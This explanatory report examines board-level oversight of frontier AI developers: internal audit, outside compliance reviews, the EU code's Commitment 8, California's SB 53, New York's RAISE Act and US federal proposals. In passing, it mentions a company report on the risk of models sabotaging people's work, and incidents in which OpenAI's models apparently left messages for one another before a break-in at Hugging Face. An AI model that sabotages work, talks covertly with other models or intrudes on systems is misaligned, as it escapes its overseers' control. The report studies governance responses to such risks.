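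According to the proposal, no type of reviewer is ideal. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about advanced AI. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never done a compliance review. The proposal therefore suggests a joint team for developers that want technical expertise. For most of the work, the best option is an accounting firm that hires AI specialists.

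Reviewers also have to turn vague promises into something they can check. If a developer promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, a reviewer could ask whether two named people monitor it, whether staff reconsider the main threats every quarter and whether the team meets after each release. These questions have yes-or-no answers, so managers and reviewers have less to argue about. But a company could answer yes to all of them and still have a poor safety case.

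Homewood and colleagues describe reviews at several levels of ambition. In the most modest version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. At Tarn, accountants doing this review could have found the committee's votes on the nine listed releases and missed all seven misclassified upgrades. In the most ambitious version, specialists also interview staff and examine logs and models, and the company publishes a summary every year. Even then, a company that failed the review would delay only certain activities, and only until it complied in key areas.

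The authors think outside reviews would make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Some employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers, but others may stay silent because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a launch. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient, since they want the client to hire them again. Outsiders can also leak secrets, and the authors cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

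Internal audit and outside reviews therefore work better together. Internal auditors are present all year and can follow a problem until managers fix it, while an outsider's opinion is more credible to the public. A committee could have its own auditors check every release and hire an outside firm to repeat some of their work. The committee should choose that firm itself, as an audit committee chooses the outside auditor, and receive the full report directly. The assessors now working inside OpenAI do not replace such a review, because they mainly study models and tests rather than whether staff obtained the required approvals.

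### Adoption by AI developers

Schuett wrote in 2024 that, based on public information, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though they might have similar units under other names. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw "little evidence" that assurance at these companies covered overall governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Most of the assurance concerned narrower questions, such as whether a model had a particular dangerous ability or whether the company met a security standard.

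Some developers had arrangements similar to internal audit. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed by May 2025 to commission outside compliance reviews. Anthropic also has a team that looks for ways its alignment methods could fail. In 2025 that team reviewed a company report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed the report externally. Such a team can challenge colleagues effectively, but to count as internal audit under the IIA's standards, it would have to report to the board, and the directors would have to approve its plan and the appointment of its head.

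Stock market rules put only limited pressure on AI companies to set up internal audit, since Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not require it. Meta has an internal audit unit, but such a unit can spend all its time on accounts, privacy and computer security without auditing the safety of AI models. Companies could show whether their auditors cover model safety by publishing which parts of their safety frameworks the auditors examined, how many days they spent and which committee received the results, none of which would help anyone misuse a model.

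At OpenAI, the auditors might need to report to two boards, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company. The IIA's standards allow for organizations with more than one governing body, so a chief audit executive could report on safety to the committee and on everything else to the company's board. The foundation already has the right to use the company's staff, but it would have to ensure that the auditors no longer answered only to the company's managers.

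A fairly small group of researchers supports the proposal. Schuett is also an author of the paper on outside reviews, and Gomez and colleagues thanked its lead author, Aidan Homewood, for his advice. Their case rests largely on experience in other industries. A developer could test it by auditing the approvals for its last ten releases, which would take a few weeks and require no access to model weights. Schuett does not think developers should always be the ones to decide whether to have internal audit, and expects that governments will eventually need to regulate them, possibly by requiring it. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage severe risks, but lets them choose how to provide it.

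## What the EU code and US state laws require of boards

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require a developer's board to have a safety committee. An EU code of practice treats such a committee as one way to show that a company has assigned responsibility for risk properly. California requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety warnings with their directors. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to publish how they govern themselves but lets them decide the board's role.

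### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include major accidents, weapons and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) turns this duty into ten commitments. Commitment 8 divides responsibility within the company into four roles and describes who could fill them.

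| Role | Task | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
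| Assurance | Tell the oversight body whether the company's processes are adequate | A chief audit executive with an internal audit unit, plus outside reviewers where appropriate |

The scheme closely resembles the three lines model, with directors overseeing all three lines. A signatory that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its models' risks, is presumed to have met this part of the code. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director.

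The underlying duty is looser. A developer must define the four responsibilities and divide them among directors, executives, operating teams and any auditors in a way that suits its structure. The developer could therefore leave oversight with the full board, as Alphabet largely does, but it would probably lose the presumption and might have to explain to regulators why the arrangement works.

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its foundation, and Anthropic's trust is a shareholder, so neither is a committee of the company's own board. Both companies could try to rely on the code's phrase "suitable independent body", which its glossary does not define. Regulators could accept both bodies, or object that most members of OpenAI's committee also appear to be directors of the company they oversee.

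None of the four roles includes a veto. The oversight body oversees the company's processes, and the code lets each developer decide who approves a release. But a safety framework or model report counts as "confirmed" only once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so managers who skip a required committee vote depart from the code as well as from company policy.

The roles also apply throughout a model's life, including development before release and use inside the company. A committee with the oversight role should therefore have been learning about the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face incident, even if it had no power to stop such testing.

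Commitment 8 also requires directors and senior executives to oversee the resources that people in these roles receive, including staff, money, information and the computing power a safety team needs to run its tests. A committee with the oversight role can claim resources too. This could help OpenAI's committee, which has no known staff of its own.

The last part of the commitment is about risk culture. The code's examples of a healthy culture include pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking, and staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company does not retaliate against people who give regulators information about systemic risks, if they reasonably believe the information is true. These are indicators, so a company does not have to show every one. Directors would learn more from such a survey than from the figure Boeing relied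 on, the number of employees who had completed their safety training.

The division of roles needs more clarification than the rest of Commitment 8, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 28, 2026), which provides a detailed checklist for it. Among other principles, the report applies the rule that EU law should be read so that it has practical effect. By that standard, a committee that never saw a test result would be a poor candidate for the oversight role, whatever its charter said.

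### Signing the code, and enforcement

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company limited legal protection. Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act's formal presumption of conformity applies only to official technical standards. The presumption in Commitment 8 therefore covers only compliance with the code, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. The main benefits of signing are less paperwork and more certainty about what regulators expect, according to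 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

A company that does not sign the code must show that its other measures satisfy the Act, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained when the code came out. Meta could do that without a safety committee or a chief risk officer if its own arrangements controlled the risks equally well. The Commission once had the power to make a code binding on every developer in the EU, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, removed that power, so the Commission cannot impose Commitment 8 on Meta that way.

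The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the office's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million.

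The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, the part of the Act that Commitment 8 interprets. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and the number of recipients as more than 30. The office also launched a whistleblower tool that lets employees who distrust their company's own channels report directly to the regulator.

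Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the incidents involving OpenAI's models by saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It does not appear to have fined a developer yet or formally decided whether any developer has complied with Commitment 8.

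### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out its procedures. The statute does not mention a safety committee there, or require directors to approve the framework or a release. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive makes every decision, if that were true.

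Directors do appear in the law's employee protections. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report anonymously that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety provisions. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

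This is a stronger right to information than many safety committees get from their charters, because managers cannot legally keep the reports to themselves. Boeing's committee, for example, has no duty to read employees' submissions. The California rule has several gaps, though:

- Quarterly reports are slow. If an OpenAI employee had filed a report in May 2026 about models leaving messages for one another, the directors might lawfully have first seen it in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.
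- The reports go to the developer's own directors. If a subsidiary trained the model, a corporate group could argue that the subsidiary's directors, who may all be executives, are the only ones who must see them.
- Other overseers have no right to the reports under the statute. Anthropic's trustees are not directors. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is not a director of the company either, but his rights as an observer on its board should bring him the same papers.

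SB 53 also bars retaliation against these employees for reporting such concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not protect them when they talk to journalists or outside research groups, so it may be of limited use in a dispute like the one over the three employees OpenAI dismissed.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a negligible share for the largest.

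The indirect effect on directors may be greater. Delaware courts are most willing to enforce directors' oversight duty when a company has broken a law. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its safety framework had usually broken only a promise. Now it may also be violating a statute, and shareholders could ask what the directors did to monitor compliance. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues had already found phrases such as "may consider" in most of the frameworks they scored in 2025.

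### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendment, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. Both laws now require large developers to publish frameworks that describe their internal governance, including how they respond to incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

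New York did not copy the rule that brings employees' warnings to directors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out whistleblower protections and the outside audits that earlier drafts would have required. The law does require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. By comparison, Boeing's directors took more than three weeks to hold a call about the first 737 MAX crash. A committee that wants any say in what a developer reports to the state will need a procedure for meeting at a day's notice.

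The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
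| Safety committee | Helps to earn a presumption under the code | Not required | Not required |
| Internal governance | Four roles, set out in the framework | Described in the framework | Described in the framework |
| What directors must receive | Assurance, unless another independent body receives it | Employees' anonymous reports, at least quarterly | Nothing specified |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
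| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A federal challenge could invalidate either state law. President Trump has signed an executive order that suggests several ways to challenge state AI laws, including action by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

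### How developers describe their compliance

A single document can cover both the EU code and California's law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how, with separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Real developers have taken different approaches.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both the EU code and the US state laws. It gives the Safety and Security Committee "oversight", which is also the code's name for its first role. The committee's power to halt releases goes beyond the code and comes from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, who also enforces SB 53.

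In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. That policy requires the board and the trust to approve certain risk reports. Unless the compliance framework repeats that requirement, California could not penalize Anthropic for skipping the votes.

Anthropic might also have trouble meeting the code's condition that an executive who monitors risk must not run research or products. In 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone with both jobs may understand the models very well, but he would be monitoring work he helps direct.

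Google's framework has a similar weakness. The three management councils named in the February 2025 version could support and monitor risk management, but executives lead them, so they could not provide the independent oversight the code describes. Alphabet's directors would have to provide it, and the framework did not explain how.

### Federal proposals

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety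 Promises*. A binding accord would give the US a federal rule on how boards oversee AI, although "board oversight" could mean anything from an annual briefing to a veto.

Bills in Congress focus on outside supervision. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill came from a 269-page discussion draft and that the I and E in its name stand for "Independent Evaluation". In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board, which would be a government body within the Commerce Department rather than a company board. Mills reported that their bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a four-day violation could cost as much as California's maximum.

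Dario Amodei outlined a more ambitious law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall. The law would also let the government block risky training. Evaluators with access like an employee's could give a board the independent evidence it usually lacks, though none of the five elements is about directors.

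That depends on whom the evaluators report to. Transluce will give OpenAI's committee its full findings under an agreement between the two organizations, and a statute could make such disclosure standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk reports. Publication helps outsiders, but directors also need the details that a company can justifiably withhold from the public.

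### Should the law require a committee?

US banking rules require large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee and specify who must chair it. Supporters of a similar rule for AI can point out that voluntary arrangements are uneven, since Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have no committee devoted to AI safety. Their directors can also rewrite a charter at any time, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote all other shareholders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company calling for restraint was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

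Opponents can answer that it is easier to create a committee than to make it useful. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in the year before the bank failed. A developer required to have a committee could fill it with agreeable directors, show it summaries, and cite it in court as proof of oversight. Amodei has made a broader version of this objection, writing that when the dangers of AI were less clear, early legislation risked "creating pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important risks. Anthropic therefore favored disclosure at first, though he now thinks the law should go further.

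A standard rule might also fit the leading developers badly. A law modeled on banking could force OpenAI to create a second committee on the company's board, alongside the foundation's, and it would be unclear which had the final say. Cost is a weaker objection, because only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under such a rule.

The alternative is to regulate results and let companies organize themselves. This works where a regulator can measure the result, as with pollution from a factory. A regulator can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so it would have to rely on tests. METR was not confident that Anthropic's tests and other methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Penalties after a disaster would come too late for its victims, and the company might be unable to pay for the damage.

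California and New York rely mostly on disclosure, which avoids both problems but requires much less of companies. A company can, for example, accurately disclose in its framework that nobody independent checks a release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called SB 53 a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and questioned whether disclosure was enough for catastrophic risks.

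The EU code sensibly rewards companies that set up a committee while allowing others to justify a different arrangement. Its main weakness is that it does not specify what the committee must see or when. The Federal Trade Commission's Facebook privacy order specified this much more exactly. An AI law could set similar terms for whichever independent body a developer chooses, without requiring it to be a board committee.

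The AI Office can find out how well existing committees work without a new law. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and provide evidence of them on request. The office could ask each developer how long before release its oversight body received the test results for each of its last three models.
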